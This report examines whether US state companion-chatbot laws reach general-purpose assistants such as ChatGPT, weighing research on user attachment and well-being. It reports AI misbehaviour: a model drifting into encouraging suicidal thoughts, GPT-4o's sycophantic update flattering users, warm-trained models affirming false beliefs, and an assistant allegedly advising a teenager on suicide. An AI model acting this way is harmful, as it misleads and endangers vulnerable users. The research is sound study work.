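# Should general-purpose AI assistants fall under rules written for companion chatbots?

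## What separates a companion chatbot from a general-purpose assistant?

A chatbot is a program that people use by writing or talking to it in ordinary language. Most new ones run on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them converse about almost anything. Since 2025, several US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. A *companion chatbot* is a conversational AI system that a company designs or markets, or that a statute defines, as sustaining a human-like relationship with its user. A *general-purpose assistant* is a conversational AI product that its maker offers for many tasks and does not market mainly for companionship.

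Replika and Character.AI are the usual examples of companion chatbots. *SB 243* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of California's companion chatbot bill, reports that Replika's users pick a relationship type and must pay for some types, such as partner or spouse. Users can also write a backstory for their companion. The best-known general-purpose assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people use for code, homework, letters and many other tasks.

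Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants can run on similar models, often with similar software around them. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the source code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Both groups used the same mechanisms for memory, background activity and contacting the user first, but with different settings. The assistant GAIA stores what the user has stated and excludes its own guesses, while the companion Miru stores the model's impressions of the user's moods and of how close the two have become. The contrast is not strict, since another assistant, Sentient, also records facts about health and relationships. The study did not run any of the programs or cover commercial products, so it is evidence only of how such systems can be built. Still, it suggests that companions and assistants differ mostly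 in purpose and configuration, both of which a developer or a user can change.

### How an assistant comes to act like a companion

*Relational behaviour* means outputs that create or sustain a sense of personal relationship, such as claiming feelings, recalling what the user has confided or discouraging the user from leaving. An assistant can produce a good deal of it even if no one markets it as a companion.

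A general-purpose assistant is itself a character. A newly trained language model can continue text in any voice, so developers put it through *post-training*, further rounds of training that teach it to answer as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models stay in that character. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it writes). They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction, the "Assistant Axis", and tracked each model's position along it turn by turn. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and other bounded tasks, but reliably moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own nature. In one conversation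 with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

This evidence is limited because the three models are open-weight, and smaller and older than today's commercial assistants. A model that drifts away from the assistant character also doesn't necessarily become more like a friend, since the characters at the far end of the axis include bards, hermits and ghosts. But intimate conversations are the ones that loosen the assistant character, and they are also where a stable character matters most.

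OpenAI trains its models partly on whether users like their answers. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept *sycophancy* in check. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Small-scale tests with real users had looked good because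 those users liked the model.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found, with 1,604 participants, that people who got flattering advice about a personal conflict rated it about 9% higher in quality than people who got franker advice. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Across 11 widely used models, the paper found that models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. A developer that trains a model on users' approval will therefore tend to get one that agrees with them, unless it works to prevent this.

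Warmth is distinct from agreement, but the two tend to occur together. Developers now deliberately train models to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, note that OpenAI wants its models to be "empathetic" and that Anthropic wants Claude to keep up a "warm relationship" with users. They rewrote the replies in a set of real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content, and trained five models on the result. The warm versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief, and their accuracy fell most when the user sounded sad. When three of the models were instead trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, their accuracy did not consistently decline, so the warmth itself was probably responsible.

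Memory carries personal details from one session to the next, so an assistant can bring up a sick parent or a divorce unasked a month after the user mentioned it. Memory also seems to make models more agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that agreement increased most when the model had a stored profile of the user, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a test of three memory systems that extract notes from past chats. They produced more sycophancy than giving the model the old chats to read, in large part because of the extraction step. In May 2025, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The later studies make a broader effect look likely, though its size varies a lot from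 model to model.

Many users go beyond ordinary use and assign the assistant a persona, through custom instructions (standing directions that apply to every chat) or simply by asking. The committee staff in California cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who had told ChatGPT to play an inattentive boyfriend and then fell in love with it. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built companions on top of general-purpose models by adding memory files, timers and tools. Nine described the result as a romantic partner. Six had never programmed before they began, which shows that building a companion this way takes no special skill. The study can't measure how common the practice is, because it recruited only people who had done it.

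Voice and unprompted messages make a chatbot feel more present. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a survey and interview study of people with AI companions, respondents said that bigger memory limits and new modes of input had deepened the relationship. Unprompted contact relies on a timer that wakes the model and lets it decide what to do. One woman interviewed by Feng and colleagues had set such a timer herself. When it fired, her companion looked up the website of a school she had once said she regretted not attending. She was moved, even though she knew about the timer. She said the waking was programmed, but what he did next was "something he decided at that moment". Assistants use the same sort of timer to follow up on unfinished tasks.

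Some of the relationship comes from the user, however the product is designed. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions spent a month using a study chatbot that wasn't designed for companionship. From the third week on, their responses to it became more like their responses to their own companions. These people were already used to AI companions, so the result is weak evidence of how someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet would respond.

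### Why legislatures acted in 2025

Legislators wrote rules for companion chatbots in response to deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued and campaigned for new laws, and more lawsuits followed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) recounts how parents testified before state legislatures and the US Senate. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. Five states passed chatbot laws that year. California's, known as SB 243, has drawn the most attention, and the legislature's papers on the bill show that lawmakers were unsure how to classify general-purpose assistants.

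The analysis before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 8 July 2025 groups general-purpose assistants with companion chatbots in one place and distinguishes them in another. Its summary warns that "companion chatbots, and general-use LLMs like ChatGPT, raise serious concerns", but its section on companions says that, unlike "general-use models such as ChatGPT", platforms like Replika are explicitly marketed as companions. TechNet, a technology trade group, had complained that the bill's definition covered general-purpose models even though these were much less likely to be mistaken for a human. The staff replied that the bill was about the harm that can follow from an intense relationship with a machine, whether or not the user mistakes it for a human. They said general-purpose systems could foster such relationships, so including them was "essential".

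A week later, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) relied on this contrast, describing companion bots, unlike ChatGPT or Gemini, as "explicitly designed" to form lasting bonds through avatars, memory features and paid intimacy. ChatGPT also had memory by then. But the document also lists the GPT-4o episode among the harms the bill should address.

In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. According to their complaint, he started using ChatGPT for homework, and over months it became his confidant and advised him on methods of suicide. In a letter to colleagues published by the California State Senate (2025), Stephen Padilla, the senator who wrote SB 243, described the case and argued that the bill had to keep covering general-purpose models "regularly used as companion chatbots". The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025),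 the September staff analysis for the full Assembly, mentions the death but keeps the July contrast between companions and "general-use models". Governor Gavin Newsom approved the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on 13 October.

Someone can hold both views, as the committee staff evidently did, because the contrast is about how companies sell their products and the worry is about what happens in conversation. Legislators have to base a statutory definition on one of these, or on something in between.

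### Three kinds of legal test

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), which tracked 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, sorts definitions of a companion chatbot into three models.

A *purpose-based test* turns on what a product is for. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, is the standard example: it would apply to systems that a developer designs or markets to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship. (The Forum uses the term "intent-based" for this.)

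A *capability-based test* classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of what its maker sells it for. SB 243 uses this kind of test. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), its definition covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

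A *behaviour-based test* classifies a system by what it does in conversation. New York's 2025 law uses this kind of test. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) summarises the law as covering systems that retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

Suppose a company sells an assistant for office work. One evening a user mentions that her father is dying, and the next day the assistant asks how she is coping. A purely purpose-based test would leave the product outside the law, because nobody designed or sold it for such conversations. A capability-based test would cover it even if every user only ever asked about spreadsheets. Under a behaviour-based test, the follow-up question would be part of the evidence for whether the law applies.

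Most statutes also include *carve-outs*, or exceptions, for products like customer-service bots and workplace tools. A product that does several jobs may fit an exception when used for one job but not for another. The wording of the tests is also open to argument. TechNet asked whether a chatbot that runs mock job interviews meets a "social need". The committee staff thought not, and cited the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose hierarchy of needs ties social needs to friendship, romance and family.

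Companion rules could apply to an assistant in full or in part. A law might place all its duties on the assistant's *operator*, the person or company that makes it available to users, or only some of them, such as a procedure for responding to talk of suicide but no reminders to take a break. It might also cover the operator from the start but impose particular duties only in certain conversations. SB 243 already works partly this way. The operator must give notice that the chatbot is artificial only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human, and other duties begin only once the operator knows that the user is a minor. The question about general-purpose assistants is therefore which duties should apply to them, and whether those duties should cover the whole product or only the conversations in which it acts as a companion.

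## Do people form attachments to general-purpose assistants, and with what effects?

How much that choice matters depends on how many people treat an assistant as a companion and how the relationship affects them. Some people clearly do treat one this way. By late 2025 the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had more than 75,000 members, and according to *Large Language Lovers*, the partners members write about run mainly on ChatGPT. It is harder to estimate how many people have such relationships without joining a forum, because the best usage figures count messages, not people.

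### How common it is

The main source on ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 report by OpenAI and a Harvard economist. Its sample was 1.58 million messages that adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's researchers called the 1.9% "fairly small" and contrasted it with research that ranks therapy among the core uses of chatbots.

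The 1.9% figure is a poor measure of companionship. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* describes the category as advice on relationships and feelings, plus personal reflection, so it includes someone asking how to apologise to a sister as well as someone saying good night to an AI husband. It probably also misses some companionship, since a request for an AI boyfriend's help with a cover letter looks like writing. The published shares don't show whether these errors make the figure too high or too low overall. The sample also leaves out teenagers, even though teenagers' deaths prompted many of the new laws.

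ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so even 1.9% of them is about 47 million. Estimating how many people send those messages requires guessing how many each person sends. At ten a day, there would be almost 5 million senders on a given day, and at fifty, about 1 million. Only some of them would have anything like a companion. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, so each 1% of them is 7 million people.

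OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data*, from October 2026, covers messages up to September 2026, and it too breaks topics down by message. One category, "expressing", covers messages in which a user voices views or feelings without wanting information or action. This is closer to how people talk to a companion than any topic label is, though it would also include a passing complaint about the weather. The dataset excludes business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so personal uses make up a somewhat larger share of it than of all use of OpenAI's models.

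*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites an older analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. That is very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 0.4% for all games and role-play unless the two samples came from quite different users. OpenAI's sample is the better guide to typical use because it comes from accounts on its own product.

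### How the relationships begin

Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, from its start in December 2024 to August 2025, and used a language model to label each one. Only about one post in six said how the relationship had started, and about 61% of those described an unintended start (10.2% of all posts, compared with 6.5% for a deliberate one). The most common unintended route, in 6.6% of all posts, was through work or some other practical task. One member opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, then began adding emoji and terms of endearment, and eventually gave the chatbot a name.

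These numbers are rough. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated the labelling with a second model, the two agreed only moderately. They also note that newcomers' introductions on the forum tend to follow a script, stressing that the bond grew by itself and that they aren't lonely or desperate, so someone who did go looking for an AI partner might well leave that out.

*Large Language Lovers* interviewed 13 people, none of whom had set out to start a romance with an AI. Three traced the relationship to practical tasks such as job applications, and four to creative work such as writing or role-play. Its survey of 43 people had more mixed results. Respondents could tick several reasons for first using the AI: 23% had intended to start a relationship, 65% wanted entertainment, 47% wanted emotional support and 42% wanted help with work or a hobby. Only some of them fit the familiar story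 of someone who opens an assistant for practical help and then falls in love.

Several interviewees said the relationship began when the assistant suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", or referred to itself as their boyfriend. Others described companions that seemed reluctant to let a conversation end. These accounts don't establish whether the user or the assistant started it, because they are memories of long exchanges and a language model responds to cues in what the user has already written. They do suggest that relational behaviour from a general-purpose assistant can help turn a conversation about a task into a more personal one.

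Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected, 36.7% mentioned ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, 3.5% mentioned Claude, 2.6% Character.AI and 1.6% Replika. In the survey for *Large Language Lovers*, 93% of respondents had used ChatGPT for their relationship, and respondents had been with their companions for ten months on average. The studies show that relationships on general-purpose assistants exist and can last. They can't show that most AI relationships now happen on these assistants, because Replika users have their own forum, r/replika, and the survey admitted only people who had had a relationship on a general-purpose chatbot.

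Forum posts are also a poor measure of relationships with chatbots, because a busy forum can contain far fewer relationships than its traffic suggests. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight companion forums. Although its search terms favoured the language of attachment, only 45% of the posts were about the writer's own relationship with a bot.

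People also drift into companionship on apps built for it. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they used most. Counting only the people who say they came for companionship therefore misses many of these relationships, even on a companion app. The same is likely true of general-purpose assistants, which people usually say they use for something else.

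### What the experiments found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of ChatGPT's effects on its users, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything. Some got a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The rest got impersonal prompts, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers designed the personal prompts to resemble companion use and the impersonal ones to resemble assistant use.

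Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use" (compulsive use with bad consequences). The differences between the groups were small. People with personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but slightly less dependent (by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5). People who used either voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, although this advantage faded among those who used the voices for longer each day.

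Even these comparisons are less clean than a randomised design would suggest, because Fang and colleagues adjusted the results for how long each person used the chatbot, which depended partly on the group they were assigned to. For example, people given the expressive voice used it for about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for those given text.

The trial's more worrying result is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who had started with similar scores. But the researchers set only a minimum daily time, so this result is a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but it is just as possible that people who were having a lonely month talked to ChatGPT more.

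Over the four weeks, average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all the groups. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible reasons.

The trial also provides little evidence about deep attachment. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Participants' dependence scores began close to the bottom of the scale. A month of short daily chats is very different from a ten-month relationship with a named partner, so the trial's small effects shouldn't reassure anyone about people in such relationships.

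Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the model's behaviour instead of the topic in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, running randomised trials over time with 3,532 people. A steering vector is a direction, like the "Assistant Axis", along which researchers push a model to change how it behaves. The trials used this technique to study AI that seeks a relationship with the user. As the title indicates, the effects depended on the dose and the amount of exposure. This design separates the effects of relational behaviour from those of the product's label and of the kind of person who would choose a companion app.

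### What surveys and forums add

Zhang and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on well-being, though it comes from a companion app. They asked their 1,131 Character.AI users about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging, and 237 of them also donated chat histories. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, which is roughly the opposite of what the ChatGPT trial found for heavy users. But among people who used chatbots equally intensively, those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. This gap was about as large as the one between single people and people with partners in the same analysis.

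The result also held when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots and from their chats. The gap was wider among companionship users who used chatbots most intensively and who confided most, but only when the researchers used people's stated main purpose to identify companionship. People with few close friends or relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it made up for the lack of close relationships.

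All of this comes from data collected at a single point in time, so it cannot show cause and effect. Companionship with a chatbot might lower people's well-being, or unhappy people might seek it out. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), therefore goes further than the data support.

Studies that follow people over time are better at showing whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse, and they suggest that both may happen. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people seemed more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and doing so may then have made them lonelier. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*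 describes a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that the researchers did not assign. It also suggests comfort at first and perhaps more distress later, but the researchers stress that the effects depend heavily on context. In both studies, an outside event such as a bereavement or a divorce could have made people both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot.

Forum studies are much weaker evidence of cause, but they show the benefits most clearly. Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed, 25.4% described a clear net benefit from the relationship and 3.0% a clear net harm. Reduced loneliness came up in 12.2% and better mental health in 6.2%. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to people was exhausting because every exchange seemed to hide an insult, while talking to the AI was restful and left more energy for human friends. Another said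 a companion had helped them drink less alcohol.

The same posts also describe harms, with emotional dependence appearing in 9.5%, confusion about what was real in 4.6%, avoidance of human relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. These figures are not rates among users, because the forum welcomes happy accounts, the sample consists of its most popular posts, and people who gave up on an AI relationship have little reason to stay and write about it. For the same reasons, the ratio of eight happy posts to one unhappy one may reflect the forum more than the effects of AI partners.

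*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger collection, 248,830 posts from seven forums, and found a different balance, with nearly equal numbers of benefits and harms. A language model extracted 8,207 interactions between people and their companions from the posts, and identified 11,245 statements of benefit and 10,852 of harm in those interactions. The method partly explains this balance. In one example, a user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was left blushing and distracted at work. The model recorded a benefit (improved mood), a harm (distraction) and two possible signs of behavioural addiction, though much ordinary flirting between people would meet the same standard.

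*Frictionless Love* sorts companions into ten roles, of which friend (36% of interactions) and romantic partner (31%) were the most common. Romantic partners were associated with intense attachment and with using the chatbot to manage one's mood. Disruption of daily life, such as damage to relationships or work, appeared more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). Many people ask general-purpose assistants for something close to coaching, so it would be a mistake to look for harm only in romantic relationships. These findings are inferred from what people chose to post, and Agarwal and colleagues do not present them as diagnoses.

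People who use general-purpose assistants can also be harmed when the company changes the product. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, withdrew GPT-4o, the model that many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI preferred. About 17% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied were about coping with updates and loss. One member described being unable to stop crying after an AI husband of ten months rejected a declaration of love. Another had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for the plan needed to get GPT-4o back. *Large Language Lovers* tracked the forum's tone day by day and found that it had been growing slightly more positive until the release, then began to decline. Some people preferred the new model, including one who was glad that the companion was no longer "mindlessly sycophantic".

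New safety restrictions had similar effects. Interviewees described abrupt, cold replies from companions they relied on for support. Many reworded their messages or moved the companion to another company's model, and few relationships ended. A rule that makes an assistant suddenly stop acting as a companion can therefore cause distress, and the user may go elsewhere.

### Whether companion apps are riskier

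Companion apps may carry more risk per user than general-purpose assistants. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT. Companion apps also attract people who are looking for a relationship, and Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close ties were more likely to want one from a chatbot.

But neither of these reasons shows that the app itself does more harm. No trial assigned some people to a companion app and others to a general-purpose assistant, and the large observational studies mostly cover one or the other. Every participant in the survey by Zhang and colleagues used Character.AI, and about 91% of the posts in *Frictionless Love* come from the forums for Replika and Character.AI. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is mostly about ChatGPT. Comparing the findings would mean comparing different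 people, recruited in different ways, on different measures.

The ChatGPT trial comes closest to a fair comparison of companion use and assistant use, because its personal and impersonal prompts approximated the two on the same product. Personal conversation was associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended conversation. Among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. This weighs against the idea that practical use is safe, though the effects were small and the participants did not choose their topics.

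The Character.AI survey suggests that what people do with a chatbot matters more than how much they use it. Among the app's users, companionship was associated with lower well-being, even though intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. If that pattern holds for ChatGPT, someone with an AI husband there may face about the same risk as someone with one on Character.AI. It may not hold, because the products differ in their safeguards and in how strongly they are designed to keep people talking. *Large Language Lovers* argues that updates are a greater risk on general-purpose platforms, where companionship competes with the company's other goals, although earlier research also found serious distress after updates to the companion app Replika.

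Total harm also depends on how many people are exposed, and general-purpose assistants have far more users. Character.AI had about 20 million users in early 2024. If 11.8% of them used it mainly for companionship, as in the survey, that would be about 2.4 million people. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, so it would match that number if about one in 300 of them used it mainly for companionship. The comparison is crude because the survey covered only American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month.

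## Which US state laws already cover general-purpose assistants?

California's companion chatbot law very probably covers general-purpose assistants, and so will Washington's when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the other states with such laws, coverage depends on a few words in the definition of a companion chatbot or in its exceptions.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a mid-year survey, lists the same states except Hawaii, where the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a similar bill. Neither list includes states that have acted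 since 1 September.

An example makes the laws easier to compare. A company markets an assistant for studying and coding. The assistant has no persona, but it remembers earlier chats, and one user comes back every night to talk about a breakup.

| Law | Takes effect | Words that decide the scope | Kind of test | Covers the example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Capability | Yes |
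| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" | Capability | Yes |
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | "designed to simulate" a relationship, by three listed behaviours | Purpose and behaviour | Probably not |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | "designed to simulate" a relationship, by three listed behaviours | Purpose and behaviour | Uncertain |
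| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | 1 January 2027 | "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" | Capability, with a hint of purpose | Uncertain |
| Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | "simulates human conversation and interaction" | Capability | Probably, unless an exception applies |
| Hawaii | Already in force | Human-like features and a lasting relationship, with no business exception | Capability or behaviour | Probably |
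| Georgia, Rhode Island | 2027 | Human-like features and a lasting relationship, with business exceptions | Capability or behaviour | Uncertain |
| New York, S9051-B (a bill) | 1 January 2027, if enacted | "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" | Capability | Yes |

The answers for Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island are less certain than the rest because Tobey and colleagues describe those states' laws in groups and don't quote each definition in full.

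### "Companion" in the title, capability in the definition

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), can apply to much more than companion apps like Replika. Its definition can include any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs.

The study assistant meets this definition fairly easily. It converses and adapts to the user, and if someone returns every night for consolation, that is good evidence that it can meet a social need. The definition mentions "anthropomorphic features", meaning human-like ones, but doesn't require a name, a face or a backstory. An assistant that speaks in the first person and sounds sympathetic probably has enough human-like features.

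The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, supports this reading. It states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", because many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. The committee's opinion doesn't bind a court. It also came nearly nine months after SB 243 became law, so it is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2025.

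The analysis is stronger evidence of how to read the bill it accompanied, SB 1119, which adds child-safety duties from 1 July 2027. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) records that the bill became law on 10 September. According to the committee, the bill gives "companion chatbot" the same meaning as SB 243 does. The bill's title, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026), lists an amendment to the section of SB 243 that contains the duties, but none to the section that contains the definitions. Legislators therefore used the 2025 definition for a second, heavier set of duties after their own committee had pointed out that it could include ChatGPT.

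The law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) reached a similar view soon after SB 243 passed, concluding that the definition presumably aims to capture most general-purpose language models on the market. On its reading, a model is likely covered if a user can prompt it to seem human and it can hold a conversation of several turns. That reading is slightly too broad, because SB 243 refers to a relationship "across multiple interactions", which more naturally means separate visits than successive messages in one chat. An assistant that forgot everything when the user closed the window would therefore be harder to classify than ZwillGen suggests. But the large commercial assistants now have memory, and so does the assistant in the example.

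The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also has "companion chatbots" in its title and defines them by what they can do. It covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, but it leaves out California's phrase about "social needs". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) describes California's definition as slightly wider because of that phrase. The phrase probably widens the definition because it is followed by "including by", which makes the ability to sustain a relationship one way of meeting social needs, whereas Washington requires that ability. A chatbot with no memory that was very good at consoling people might therefore fall under California's law and not Washington's. The study assistant has a memory, so it meets both definitions.

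As filed on 31 December 2025, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) covered any system that "simulates a sustained human-like relationship" by remembering the user, asking unprompted personal or emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. This definition did not refer to how the system was designed or marketed. The draft also exempted "underlying general purpose AI models" unless a company offered them as companions or they behaved as companions. The version that passed has neither this behaviour-based definition nor the exemption.

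The switch from behaviour to capability extends the bill to every assistant. The missing exemption is weaker evidence that the legislature intended this, because it concerned underlying models, not finished products like ChatGPT. The final text also removed the word "develops" from the definition of an operator, so a company that only supplies a model to other businesses is not an operator merely because it built the model. Legislators may therefore have thought that the exemption was no longer needed.

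### Design and behaviour together

New York and Oregon have narrower definitions. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) gives the text of Article 47, the state's 2025 law. The law defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" through the same three behaviours as Washington's first draft, except that the unprompted questions must be about emotions. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) lists almost the same behaviours.

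The Future of Privacy Forum classes both laws as behaviour-based. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), the Forum's side-by-side chart, uses the same label for Oregon's law and contrasts it with the capability-based laws of California and Washington. The label fits the three behaviours but leaves out the words "designed to simulate", which belong to a purpose-based test. An assistant that did all three things without being designed to simulate a relationship would arguably fall outside both laws. The Forum warns that tools nobody designed as companions could still be subject to Oregon's law, but that is possible only if a court treats the behaviour as proof of the design.

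In the example, two of the three behaviours are clearly present, since the assistant remembers the user and they talk about the breakup every night. It is harder to tell whether the assistant asks unprompted emotional questions. If the user describes a bad phone call with an ex and the assistant asks how it felt, that is arguably a direct response to what the user wrote. The question would be unprompted if the user asked for help with code and the assistant first asked whether they were sleeping any better since the breakup. Both definitions join the three behaviours with "and", so an assistant that offered comfort only when asked would fall outside them, however attached the user had become.

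Even if the assistant asked such questions, someone would have to show that its maker had designed it to simulate a relationship. The company would point out that it advertises the assistant for study and coding help and gave it no persona. A user who sued could reply that the company chose to add memory and trained the model to be warm and to follow up on personal news, and that the definition lists memory and follow-up questions as the means of simulating a relationship. Neither law defines "designed" or specifies whether simulating a relationship must be the main aim or can be one of several.

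Oregon's definition is also ambiguous. The words "that are designed" come right after a mention of algorithms that recognise emotion, so they could apply to those algorithms alone. On that reading, any system that uses AI could qualify without being designed to simulate a relationship, if it met the rest of the definition. A court would probably avoid that result by applying the design requirement to the whole system.

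The design requirement matters most for personas that users create themselves. If the user told the study assistant to talk like an affectionate boyfriend, the California and Washington definitions would still cover it. In New York and Oregon, the company could argue that the user had designed the relationship. The same argument applies to the women who build companions from general-purpose models with custom instructions and memory files, at least for the companion's personality.

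### Laws that cover simulated conversation

Five states have definitions that don't mention a relationship. Tobey and colleagues report that the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska extend to any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. "Simulates" describes a behaviour, but in practice the definition tests capability, with a very low threshold. Every chatbot does this whenever someone uses it, so nobody needs to examine the conversations to know that the system qualifies.

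That wording covers the study assistant from the start, regardless of the breakup. An exception might still exclude it, since all five laws have some exceptions for business tools or other narrow functions.

Colorado's law is harder to classify because its scope depends on the word "primarily." According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary of the act, the law covers an AI system that is open to the general public and "primarily" simulates human conversation and interaction. A coding assistant could fit that description because it does everything through conversation, and even a request to fix a program gets a reply in friendly sentences. It could also fall outside the description because the user wants a working program and uses conversation only to ask for it. Both readings are reasonable,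 and they lead to opposite results for almost every general-purpose assistant.

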